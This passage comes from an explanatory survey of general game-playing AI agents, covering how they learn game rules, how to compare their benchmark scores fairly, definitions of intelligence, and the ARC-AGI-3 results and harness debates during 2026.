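Other agents experiment more formally. The agent in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) attaches a prediction to every batch of actions, so each batch tests that prediction. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) have the model write the game's rules as a program. The agent checks the program against its record of past moves, corrects any mismatches, and plans by running it. A person can read this program, unlike the network weights that served as MuZero's learned substitute for the rules.

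A language model keeps what it learns about a new game in text, whereas AdA kept it in its hidden state. The outer loop is now pretraining followed by RL, and it covers a much wider family of tasks than XLand did. Finding the rules of an unfamiliar game is also somewhat like finding a bug in a program, which these models practise a lot.

### Where the notes go wrong

An agent's notes can be wrong even when it wins. *Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) compares human players of LS20 with an agent that uses the same Qwen model. In one game, the agent stepped on the white plus, saw a flash and concluded that it had collected the plus, when it had actually turned the key. It walked to the goal, which opened, as it would have under either explanation. The agent corrected its mistake only later. In half of the 18 human recordings, the player turned the key a second time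 before entering the goal, which gave them another chance to see what the plus does.

The agent also failed to act on what it had noticed. In all four recorded games, it identified a new tile on the third level as a colour changer, but in three of them it still walked to the goal with a key of the wrong colour and lost a life.

Aioanei and colleagues tried to fix this by training the model to check its rules. It checked far more often but completed fewer levels of games it had not trained on, because the checks used up its limited time. Help from the harness, the software around the model, can also lower performance. The agent completed 41 levels when the harness added an automatic summary of the game to every turn, compared with 45 without the summaries. The summaries took up context, so the harness had to delete the agent's earlier history more often.

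Losing that history can hurt a model's performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the improvement to keeping the model's earlier reasoning and compressing the context when it grows too long. ARC Prize's standard harness lets models choose which notes to carry forward, and by November 2026 its leaderboard listed GPT-6.2 at 100%.

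Learning by writing works best when the game pauses while the model thinks. Luo and colleagues tested models on four game benchmarks, with and without these pauses. Without them, the average score of GPT-5.6 Sol, a large OpenAI model, fell by 34.5 points to 17.6. A much smaller model trained on play lost only 4.4 points and scored 29.5. One solution is to combine a large model with one trained on play. DeepMind had Gemini Pro watch SIMA 2's play, give it a new instruction every few steps and keep a written summary as a longer memory.

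### Does playing games improve other abilities?

If games exercise general reasoning, RL on games might make a model better at other tasks. SPIRAL, a method that Liu and colleagues published in 2025, has one language model play both sides of simple text games. The reward is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Because some sides have an edge, SPIRAL subtracts the average reward for that game and side from each result. If the first player in noughts and crosses averages +0.4 and the second player averages −0.4, a win counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second.

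A model can win such games using tricks that are useless elsewhere, such as remembering that a king beats a queen. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, therefore had GPT-4 grade the model's written reasoning, and changed the advantage to

A = A_game × φ + 0.2 × ψ

Here φ runs from 0 for reasoning tied to the game to 1 for general methods such as listing the cases and comparing expected values. The second grade, ψ, runs from −1 to +1 and measures whether the reasoning gets deeper as the game goes on. If a win has an advantage of 0.6, the total is 0.8 when φ = 1 and ψ = 1. When φ = 0 and ψ = −1, the total is −0.2, so training discourages that way of playing even though it won. In lost games A_game is usually negative, so, oddly, general reasoning receives the full penalty and game-specific reasoning receives none from that term.

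Feng and colleagues used Stratagem to train a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a negotiation game. On the AIME, a hard American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, the trained model solved six of the 2024 problems instead of three, and four of the 2025 problems instead of one. Larger tests are more informative. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, Stratagem reached 76%, five points more than SPIRAL, and on a coding test it scored ten points higher than the original model. SPIRAL's benefit looks less secure, because when Feng and colleagues ran it on another mathematics competition it scored 45%, below the 50% the model scored before any training.

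The result is striking for three such simple games, but the games themselves may not explain all of the gain. The starting model had only been pretrained, so some of the gain could come from practice at writing out its reasoning and finishing with an answer, which RL on many other tasks would also provide.

Training on some games can also help a model play new ones. In Luo and colleagues' Game2Player project, an AI agent adapted web games into 568 training environments. After a model trained on 307 hours of play from these environments, its average progress on a separate game benchmark rose from 30% to 53%. In another study, a small model learned from hand-programmed players of two or three browser games and then tried two new games. It completed the first task in 26 of 30 runs in one game and 24 of 30 in the other, compared with 19 and 12 for the best results among the other methods. No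 method ever completed the second, longer task.

### Experience or pretraining?

All these agents start from human knowledge. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard RL textbook, argue that models have learned nearly all they can from human data in fields such as mathematics, coding and science. A model that imitates human reasoning may also copy human mistakes. Silver and Sutton want agents that learn mainly from their own experience, over long periods rather than in short, separate conversations. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, and Sutton's Oak Lab both aim to build such agents.

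AlphaGo Zero is Silver and Sutton's best precedent, since it surpassed AlphaGo without learning from human games. But Go has exact rules, a clear winner and a simulator that can play millions of games. Most real-world tasks have none of these, and critics have raised safety concerns about Silver and Sutton's ideas for where the rewards would come from instead.

Other researchers expect pretrained models to be enough, given more RL and better memory. They can point to agents that work out the rules of new games while their weights stay fixed, and to how much training an agent needs when it starts from nothing, as DreamerV3 did in Minecraft. A head start is so valuable because, as in the GRPO example, a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail.

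Many systems combine these methods. SIMA 2 began with pretraining, then copied people, and then practised on tasks that no person had set. It is unclear whether an agent can store everything it learns as text or whether its weights have to keep changing. Text works well for rules but seems to work badly for physical skill, since no prompt that the SIMA Team tried got Gemini Pro to play competently, while training on play did.

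Language models can sometimes play a game by writing code. Luo and colleagues describe four agents, running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, that wrote 2,783 programs to control their players in Minecraft. The agents defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent, after about 27 hours. They played on the Easy setting and used a library of ready-made commands instead of a keyboard and mouse, and the result comes from a single run. Silver and Sutton envision agents that keep learning for much longer, over years.

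## Why is it hard to compare specialist and general agents?

MuZero practised every Atari game in its test and beat the human benchmark on most of them. SIMA 2 failed at nearly half the types of Minecraft task in its test, but it had not practised Minecraft, so these results don't show that MuZero is the better agent. Even agents that play the same games are hard to rank, because the order can change depending on how researchers average the scores or how much practice each agent had.

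### From game scores to one number

A score of 900 could be excellent in one Atari game and hopeless in another. Researchers therefore usually convert it into a human-normalised score:

human-normalised score = 100% × (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

If random play earns 200 points in a game, the reference human earns 1,200 and the agent earns 900, the agent's normalised score is (900 − 200) / (1,200 − 200) = 70%. Scores can become extreme when the human barely beats random play. If the human had earned only 210, the same 900 points would count as 7,000%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) mentions two real agents that scored above 5,000% on one game, James Bond.

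Suppose two agents play the same five games, with these normalised scores:

| Agent | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 | Game 5 | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000% | 80% | 60% | 20% | 10% | 434% | 60% | 53% |
| B | 110% | 105% | 100% | 95% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A's mean is far higher because a huge score in a single game raises the whole average. If A doubled its score on game 1, its mean would rise to 834%, but it would still be worse than the human at the other four games.

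The median is the score on the middle game, so an agent can get a decent median by doing well in about half the games, however badly it does in the rest. A could drop to zero on games 4 and 5 and keep its median of 60%.

The interquartile mean leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the scores (here, one score from each end) and averages the rest. A high result depends on solid performance across the middle of the range. Those two zeros would lower A's figure from 53% to 47%. Agarwal and colleagues recommend this measure, but it excludes the worst quarter of the results, which matter a lot when judging how general an agent is. They also suggest the "optimality gap", the average shortfall below 100%. A's gap is 46 points and B's is 3.

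The same choice arises when agents play each other. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compares agents trained by two methods to play a card game. One method produced agents with uneven records, such as one that won 76% of its games against its easiest opponent and 37% against its hardest. The other produced a champion that won between 49% and 70% of its games against every opponent. When the ranking counted matches won instead of games won, so that a large win counted the same as a narrow one, the four best of the uneven agents fell by five to eight places.

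### Luck in training

Two training runs of the same algorithm can end with very different scores, because chance affects both the network's starting weights and what the agent tries. Five runs on each of about 50 Atari games take more than 1,000 days of computing on a graphics processor, so most papers report only three to ten runs per game.

Agarwal and colleagues measured how much median scores vary when they are based on only a few runs. They used Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that gives an agent only two to three hours of play in each. They ran five algorithms 100 times each, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs and calculated the median that a paper with only those runs would have reported. These medians varied so much that published rankings could easily be wrong. For example, the algorithm DER had a lower published score than OTR but may be better. Many researchers believed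 that 20 or 30 runs were enough, but a reliable median required 50 to 100, while a reliable interquartile mean required far fewer.

They found similar problems in Procgen. One method, which its developers had presented as an improvement on an earlier one, had only a 40–50% chance of beating the earlier method on a randomly chosen game.

The largest general agents are the hardest to check with repeated training runs. The results for Lee and colleagues' multi-game network and the scaling comparisons for AdA come from single runs, so we can learn very little from small differences between such agents.

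### Which human?

The "human level" on the usual Atari scale is the score of the games tester from the DQN study. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) instead compared agents with human world records in 58 games. The median record is 4,400% on the usual scale, so an agent can score several times the "human level" and still be far below the best people.

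Toromanoff and colleagues then used a scale on which the world record was 100%. The median originally reported for Rainbow, a successor to DQN, was about 200% on the usual scale. Their improved version of Rainbow reached a median of 3.1% on the new scale and beat the record in four games. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) lists four later agents with medians between about 25% and 51% of the record. Agent57's success on all 57 games was measured against the usual human benchmark, not the records.

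World records are a harsh standard for a general agent. Different people hold them, so an agent that plays 58 games is compared with specialists, each playing their best game. The games tester's scores are a fairer standard for judging whether an agent plays like a competent person, but "superhuman" ought to mean better than the world record.

### The rules of the test

Atari games have no source of randomness, so the same sequence of button presses always gives the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) shows how an agent can exploit this. The paper's program, the Brute, records the sequences it has tried and replays the best one, with occasional random changes to look for a better one. In Asterix, it averaged 6,909 points, compared with 3,501 for DQN.

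Machado and colleagues then added "sticky actions", which gave the console a 25% chance at every step of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The Brute's average fell to 308, while DQN's fell only to 3,123. Without this change, the Brute, which had memorised one sequence of actions, would have looked twice as good as DQN, which responds to the screen.

Scores also depend on how long each attempt can last. In some easy games the agent never dies, so it scores about six times as much in 30 minutes as in five. When Toromanoff and colleagues tested Rainbow, it beat the world record in no games with a five-minute limit, in one with a 30-minute limit, and in three with no limit.

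Papers also differ in which score they report. Some give the average at the end of training, while others give the best score at any point, which makes an agent look better than it is if its performance later collapses. Agarwal and colleagues found that much of CURL's apparent lead over another algorithm, DER, came from this kind of difference. When they scored DER by CURL's rules, it did far better than CURL.

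Evaluation rules can affect scores almost as much as years of research. When Toromanoff and colleagues retested Rainbow with sticky actions and two other standard rules, its median score relative to human world records fell from 4.2% to 2.6%. This 1.6-point drop is nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap between Rainbow and DQN under equal rules.

### Unequal budgets

In the 2021 review, two agents have almost the same median score relative to the world records, 50.5% and 50.6%, but one trained on 10 billion frames per game and the other on 200 million. A table of final scores would not show this difference in training.

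The amount of practice can also be hard to compare. Many agents repeat each action for four frames, so 200 million frames may mean only 50 million decisions. Some early studies gave every agent the same number of attempts at a game, but in many games a good player survives longer, so agents that learned quickly also got more practice. Machado and colleagues recommend counting all frames, including the skipped ones, and reporting scores at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames so that readers can compare agents at the same point in training.

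Whether specialists or a general agent need less computing also depends on the number of games. Suppose a general agent needs 1,000 units of computing for its initial training and one more unit to learn each new game, while a specialist needs 50 units per game. Five games would take 250 units with specialists and 1,005 with the general agent, while 100 games would take 5,000 units with specialists and 1,100 with the general agent. Both comparisons are correct, so a developer can make either kind of agent look more efficient by choosing how many games to include.

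Language models are even harder to compare with specialists, because nobody knows how many pages of text are equivalent to a frame of a game. *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?* (2025) tried to compare the computing and data that language models and specialist card programs need, but concluded that a fair comparison was infeasible because the specialists' developers had disclosed too little and the hardware differed.

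A model can also use more or less computing during the test. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% of a set of ARC puzzles at $0.81 per puzzle. With a harness that repeatedly checked and refined its answers, it solved 54% at $31 per puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that systems with similar accuracy on ARC puzzles can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

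### Unequal help

Agents often receive information that a person at the console would have to work out. An Atari joystick and button allow 18 actions, but in many papers the agent gets only those that do something in the game. In some, a training attempt also ends whenever the agent loses a life, which gives it a hint that losing lives is bad. The Schema Network's list of objects and DreamerV3's one-step crafting command are larger advantages of the same kind.

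General agents often get different help than specialist agents do. Luo and colleagues contrast a language model that calls ready-made commands with a policy that has to use the keyboard and mouse. If the model calls "collect wood" and software finds the tree, the success is partly due to the software. Giving every model the same help can reduce the problem. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, LMGame-Bench, that supplies aids for perception and memory and standardises the prompts. LMGame-Bench scores are for a model with those aids, so they are not comparable with scores from a test without them.

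People have advantages that don't appear in a list of inputs, such as knowing that ladders are for climbing and that skulls mean danger. In River Raid, a player can shoot a fuel container for points or collect it to fly for longer. Toromanoff and colleagues found that agents did not recognise the fuel as useful and soon ran out.

### Has the agent met the game before?

A specialist can fairly be tested on the game it trained on. Claims about a general agent may depend on the game being new to it, but if its model was trained on much of the internet, the training data may have included a guide to that game.

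*FlashAdventure* (2025) tested directly for contamination by asking two language models about specific situations in adventure games, to see whether they had already learned the answers in training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no sign of this. GPT-4o showed some contamination in three of ten questions, but it played worse than Claude. In one case, it had information about something in the game but still failed to carry out the right action. Contamination therefore makes a score harder to interpret but doesn't necessarily raise it.

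Keeping the test puzzles secret helps, but they can still be familiar to a system that has trained on enough similar ones. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues believe this was happening with the first two ARC benchmarks, though they could not tell how much it raised scores or whether any developer did it on purpose.

Developers can also fit a method to the test games without training on them, by choosing settings that happen to suit them. Machado and colleagues recommend choosing settings on one group of games and testing on another, but they found that many researchers did not do this.

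Games have an advantage over fixed sets of questions because, as *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) points out, play keeps producing new situations, so a model can't simply recall the answers. But in a game like noughts and crosses, two competent players always draw, so the results don't show whether one of them is much more capable in general.

### Universal intelligence

Perfect bookkeeping would still leave open how to measure generality itself. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turn this into a formula:

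Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), with the sum over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which supplies the observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
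- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen "reference machine", an idealised computer.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one of 20 bits about 1/1,000,000. An agent that earns 0.1 in the simpler environment gains about 100 times as much from it as a perfect agent gains from the more complex one.

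Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence can rank a specialist below a much simpler general learner. They compare Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, with a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. The basic learner has the higher universal intelligence because it does a little better than chance in a great many simple environments, while Deep Blue excels in one fairly complex environment and fails in almost all others.

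Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because finding K would require running every shorter program to see whether it produces the same description. Some of those programs never stop, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents on a sample of randomly generated environments instead, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, worked on a practical test of this sort. Legg and Hutter also argue that a definition need not be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any pattern, although no test can check for every pattern.

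A deeper problem is that the weights depend on the choice of reference machine. One could build a machine on which the one-bit program "0" describes chess and every other program has to start with "1". Chess would then have a weight of 1/2, and all the other environments together would have at most 1/2. Deep Blue would score close to 0.5 from chess alone, and an agent that always lost at chess could never score above 0.5. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Eight years later, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) concluded that the measure, which Hutter had helped to devise, is "entirely subjective".

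Others dispute the weighting itself. It rests on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that as a reason to give simple environments more weight. The formula also doesn't measure how an agent acquired its abilities, so an agent with every answer built in would score as well as one that had to learn them.

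### Skill-acquisition efficiency

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, built his definition of intelligence around that last point. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that developers can "buy" skill by building in knowledge of the task or adding training data. With unlimited data, even a program that looks up the most similar stored situation and repeats the stored move could master a video game. Chollet mentions that players who were not champions found ways to beat OpenAI Five reliably within days of its public release, despite its vast practice.

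He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, the contribution of each task is

value of the task × skill reached × G / (P + E)

and a system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. P stands for priors, E for experience and G for generalisation difficulty. To define them, let S be the shortest program that performs the task well enough, and let H(S) be its length in bits. H(S | x) is the length of the shortest program that can produce S when it is given x.

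- P = [H(S) − H(S | A₀)] / H(S), where A₀ is the system before it starts on the task. P is the share of the solution that the system already contains.
- E = Σ [H(S | Aₜ) − H(S | Aₜ, dₜ)] / H(S), where Aₜ is the system at step t and dₜ is the data it receives at that step. E adds up the relevant information that is new to the system.
- G = H(S | T, A₀) / H(S), where T is the shortest program that does perfectly in training. G is the share of the solution that neither the training solution nor the original system supplies. (Chollet's text calls it the share they explain, but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained, which fits his argument.)

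Suppose the shortest solution to a task has 1,000 bits. A system starts with 100, training supplies 600, and it has to work out the other 300 itself. Dividing each by 1,000 gives P = 0.1, E = 0.6 and G = 0.3, so G / (P + E) is about 0.43. A slower learner reaches the same skill but needs to see much of the information again, so its experience adds up to 1,300 bits. Its ratio is 0.3 / 1.4, or about 0.21, so it counts as half as intelligent on this task.

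If the simplest solution to the training situations already passes the test, G is zero and the agent gets no credit for the task, whatever its score. A specialist whose test closely resembles its training therefore gets almost no credit. Legg and Hutter's measure also ranks specialists low, but the two definitions give different results for pretrained models. Broad pretraining raises an agent's universal intelligence if it helps the agent in more environments. Under Chollet's definition, it also raises P, which lowers the credit for each task described in the model's pretraining data.

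Chollet's quantities also depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly. People have to use a stand-in, such as the action count in ARC-AGI-3. That count leaves out everything an agent learned before the test. P is especially hard to estimate for a language model, because nobody can say how much of a game's solution its weights contain.

Critics also object to Chollet's definition of intelligence as learning efficiency. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) argues that "learning efficiency" is imprecise, since a system may learn well from labelled examples and badly by exploring, and that the definition wrongly assumes a constant rate of learning. It also calls the definition human-centred. Chollet accepts this and defends it, because he thinks intelligence only makes sense relative to a range of tasks, and human tasks are the only range we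 can usefully measure at present. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that it is inconsistent to define general intelligence by a human ability that Chollet considers general only "in a limited sense". This seems to be an objection to the word "general" more than to the measure, and the same paper concedes that definitions based on learning suggest something to measure, namely the speed of adaptation. It dismisses Legg and Hutter's definition as "not feasible".

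*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the more practical worry that tests built on Chollet's definition may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is nothing more. Efficiency is also the wrong measure for many purposes. Someone who needs to know whether an agent can do a job or cause harm cares about what it can do now, however much practice that took.

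### What a fair comparison must report

Since no single number settles which agent is more general, a comparison is only as good as the details that come with it. It should state:

- what the claim is about (a training method, one policy on familiar games, or learning in new ones) and exactly what was new in the test
- the score on every game, with the random and human scores behind any percentage, and how much practice the human had
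- the number of training runs, the range of uncertainty, and whether the score comes from the end of training or from the best moment
- the rules, including randomness, time limits, and whether the game waits while the agent thinks
- everything the agent learned from, including frames, demonstrations, pretraining data and computing, with scores at several budgets if possible
- the cost of each attempt during the test, and how many games share the cost of training
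- the agent's observations and actions, and any help from its harness
- whether the game, a guide to it or close relatives could have been in the training data, how the researchers checked, and which games they used to choose their settings

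## What do the ARC-AGI-3 results show about learning unfamiliar games?

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test whether AI agents can learn games that nobody has explained to them. The best language models scored below 1% at launch, but one scored 100% in November. The models improved a great deal, but their scores also depend on which games they played and how much the harness let them remember.

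### 135 games without instructions

The benchmark has 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones, which are easier than the rest and mainly show what the games are like. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models. Those models run on their developers' servers, so there is a small risk that the games will leak. The last 55 are fully private and are used in an annual competition, where agents run without an internet connection.

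An agent sees a grid in 16 colours and takes one action per turn. The available actions depend on the game and can include up to five keys, undoing the last action and clicking on a cell. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Players need only a basic grasp of objects, shapes and simple physics, and of the idea that some things on the screen pursue goals. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine the rules from earlier ones.

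The designers set a limit for random play of one win in 10,000 attempts at a level, though they were more lenient with first levels. In LS20, the game with the key that has to match the goal, random play wins the first level once in 355 attempts.

Ten members of the public tried each game, also without instructions, and the designers accepted a game only if at least two of them completed every level. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games in this sense, which doesn't imply that a typical person can. OpenAI estimated from the records of human play that the average tester scored 48%.

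### The scoring formula

The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), compares the number of actions an agent takes to finish a level with the number a person took when seeing the game for the first time. For one level, the formula is

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

where a is the agent's number of actions and h is the human baseline. To find h, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed the level by how few actions they used and takes the one in the middle, such as the third-best of five. A level that the agent doesn't complete scores 0. Only actions in the game count, so an agent can think for as long as it likes without lowering its score.

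The score for a level squares the ratio of the baseline's actions to the agent's, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. To save money, ARC Prize stops an official run once the agent has taken five times as many actions as the baseline on a level, since success at that point would earn only 4%.

Later levels also count for more. In a five-level game, level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2 and so on, for a total of 15. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on levels 1 to 3, takes twice as many actions on level 4 and fails level 5. Its score for the game is

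(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 7/15, or about 47%.

The agent completed four out of five levels but earned less than half the points. The benchmark score is the average across all games.

The cap of 1.15 allows a small bonus for beating the baseline, while preventing one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. The paper is inconsistent about the size of the bonus. The formula applies the cap before squaring, so a level can earn up to 1.15² = 132%, but the text gives the maximum as 115%, which would mean capping after squaring. If the agent in the example had completed level 5 in half the baseline number of actions, it would have scored 91% by the formula and 85% by the text.

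A second cap limits each game's score to the weighted share of levels completed, so an agent that completes four levels out of five can get at most 10/15, or 67%, however efficient it is. A benchmark score of 100% therefore requires completing every level of every game. An agent can still fall short of the human baseline on some levels and score 100%, because a bonus on one level can make up for some inefficiency on another.

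### The record from March to December 2026

StochasticGoose, an RL agent from Tufa Labs, won the first ARC-AGI-3 contest, a preview in the summer of 2025. It trained a small image network to predict which actions would change the screen, and scored 12.58% on three hidden games, largely by trying promising actions until some combination worked. When the full benchmark appeared in March 2026, language models could hardly play it. The best of them on the semi-private games, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

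Later scores come from several harnesses. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes two official ones. The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. The provider adapter also uses features from the model's developer to preserve the model's reasoning from earlier moves and condense long histories.

| 2026 | Agent | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | semi-private | standard | 0.5% |
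| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | semi-private | standard | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | public | standard | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | public | OpenAI's own | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | semi-private | standard | 30.2% |
| August | Claude Opus 5 | public | NVIDIA's AVO | 100% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | semi-private | standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | semi-private | provider adapter | 99.9% |
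| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | semi-private | standard | 70.3% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | semi-private | provider adapter | 100% |
| December | Tufa Labs' competition entry | fully private | its own, offline | 72.56% |

Even the official scores were not all measured in exactly the same way. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the foundation had time to run the model at only one level of reasoning effort, which was not the highest.

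Some comparisons of ARC-AGI-3 scores mix results from different test conditions. Many news reports set GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores come from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same mistake. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still remarkable for less than two months. NVIDIA (2026) presents its agent system, AVO, as raising Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. But the 30% comes from the semi-private games and the 100% from the easier public ones, so the system doesn't explain the whole difference.

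The progress has also been uneven. ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of scores up to November 20, includes an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash that scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, the older grid puzzles, but 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% and 2.55%. The older puzzles supply examples of the rule, whereas in ARC-AGI-3 the agent has to produce its own examples by acting. A model that is good at working from supplied examples can evidently still be bad at this. Some of the gap may also come from the harness, which isn't listed.

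Agents in the annual competition have much less computing power than the commercial models. Frieder's agent, which scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, ran for nine hours on one graphics card. To fit a model with 176 billion weights onto the card, Frieder removed some of the model's sub-networks and stored the others at three bits per weight. Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). That score is well above OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester, and the private games are harder than the public ones.

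Tufa Labs changed its approach after the preview. In June it won an interim prize with a small language model that, according to ARC Prize, plays by writing and running Python code. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers a further $700,000 for a score of 100%, which nobody has claimed yet.

### Why two memory settings tripled a score

GPT-5.6 Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI because the same model had finished Pokémon FireRed. ARC Prize had already studied the failures of two earlier models. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, its staff wrote down a correct strategy for each public game, then had coding agents compare it with the models' recorded reasoning. This analysis prompted OpenAI to look through GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, and OpenAI traced much of the model's confusion to the harness.

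The model reasons privately before each action. ARC Prize's harness deleted this reasoning after every move and kept only the moves and some brief notes. Suppose the model works out that a white tile turns the key and that the key needs two more turns. If its reply contains only the next move, the harness deletes the rest of the analysis, and the model has to work out the game again on the next screen.

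The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history holds only about 42 screens. People need about 50 actions for the sixth level of VC33, one of the public games. A model could therefore lose its first observations of that level before finishing it.

OpenAI made two changes to the harness without changing the model's weights. The new harness kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and it summarised the history when it grew too long ("compaction") instead of deleting old messages. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first. OpenAI gives only the combined result, so it is unclear how much each change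 contributed.

### Does the harness belong to the agent?

ARC Prize originally decided against harnesses because it wanted to measure how a model copes with a new problem, rather than how much human ingenuity had gone into preparing the model. It had evidence that harnesses can contain a lot of that human work. It hired researchers to build harnesses using only three of the public games, then tested them on the whole public set. In a variant of a game called TR87, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

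Scores on the public games are especially easy to inflate, since anyone can study the games first. ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. Zeng and colleagues reported about 99%, but they had rerun every game that scored below 80 with a second model and kept the better result. Extra software doesn't guarantee a good score, though. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which contains results the foundation hasn't checked, lists a score of 5.2% on the public games for an agent that ARC Prize equipped with memory and code tools.

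OpenAI's two settings, by contrast, contain nothing about ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI trains its models with them and uses them in its own products, so a test without them measures an agent that few people use. The standard harness also makes the comparison with people odd, because the human testers had no notepad but could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier.

ARC Prize replied that a common setup without any provider's special features keeps the comparison fair, The Decoder reported. That argument is reasonable because developers offer different features, and the adapter's score partly reflects their quality. OpenAI's adapter also makes the agent less transparent, because even ARC Prize can't see the reasoning it preserves, whereas anyone can read the notes that a model carries forward in the standard harness.

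Since GPT-6 Astra's release, ARC Prize has reported scores from both the standard harness and the adapter, and the ranking depends on which is used. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness, with 81.2% to GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. In ARC Prize's list of results, where the scores are evidently from the adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 100% to Fable 5.2's 97.7%.

The harness raised Astra's score, but the model itself must also have improved a lot. Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. This is TNW's best evidence that the harness matters more than the model, but it doesn't show that the 99.9% "came from a harness, not the model". With very similar settings, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3%, on easier games. Astra also did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the standard harness.

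The adapter score is better evidence of whether an agent can learn an unfamiliar game, because it comes from a system much like the one people use and the adapter gives no hints about the rules. The standard score is more useful for comparing models under equal conditions, and it partly measures how well each model decides what to write down.

Better memory also saved money. With reasoning effort set to "high" in both cases, ARC Prize paid $40,705 for Astra's run in the standard harness and $18,817 for its run in the adapter, which scored 45 points higher. The cheaper run still cost about $340 per game, compared with about $13 for each game a human tester attempted.

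### How Astra played

GPT-6 Astra wrote down what it learned in a compact notation of its own. ARC Prize quotes one plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which lists in order how to change the lengths of two mechanisms, each identified by its colour number. Other notes recorded where the controls were or which way the player was facing. ARC Prize had seen such notes from other models, but Astra's were unusually precise. The notes let the model plan several moves ahead without describing the whole screen again.

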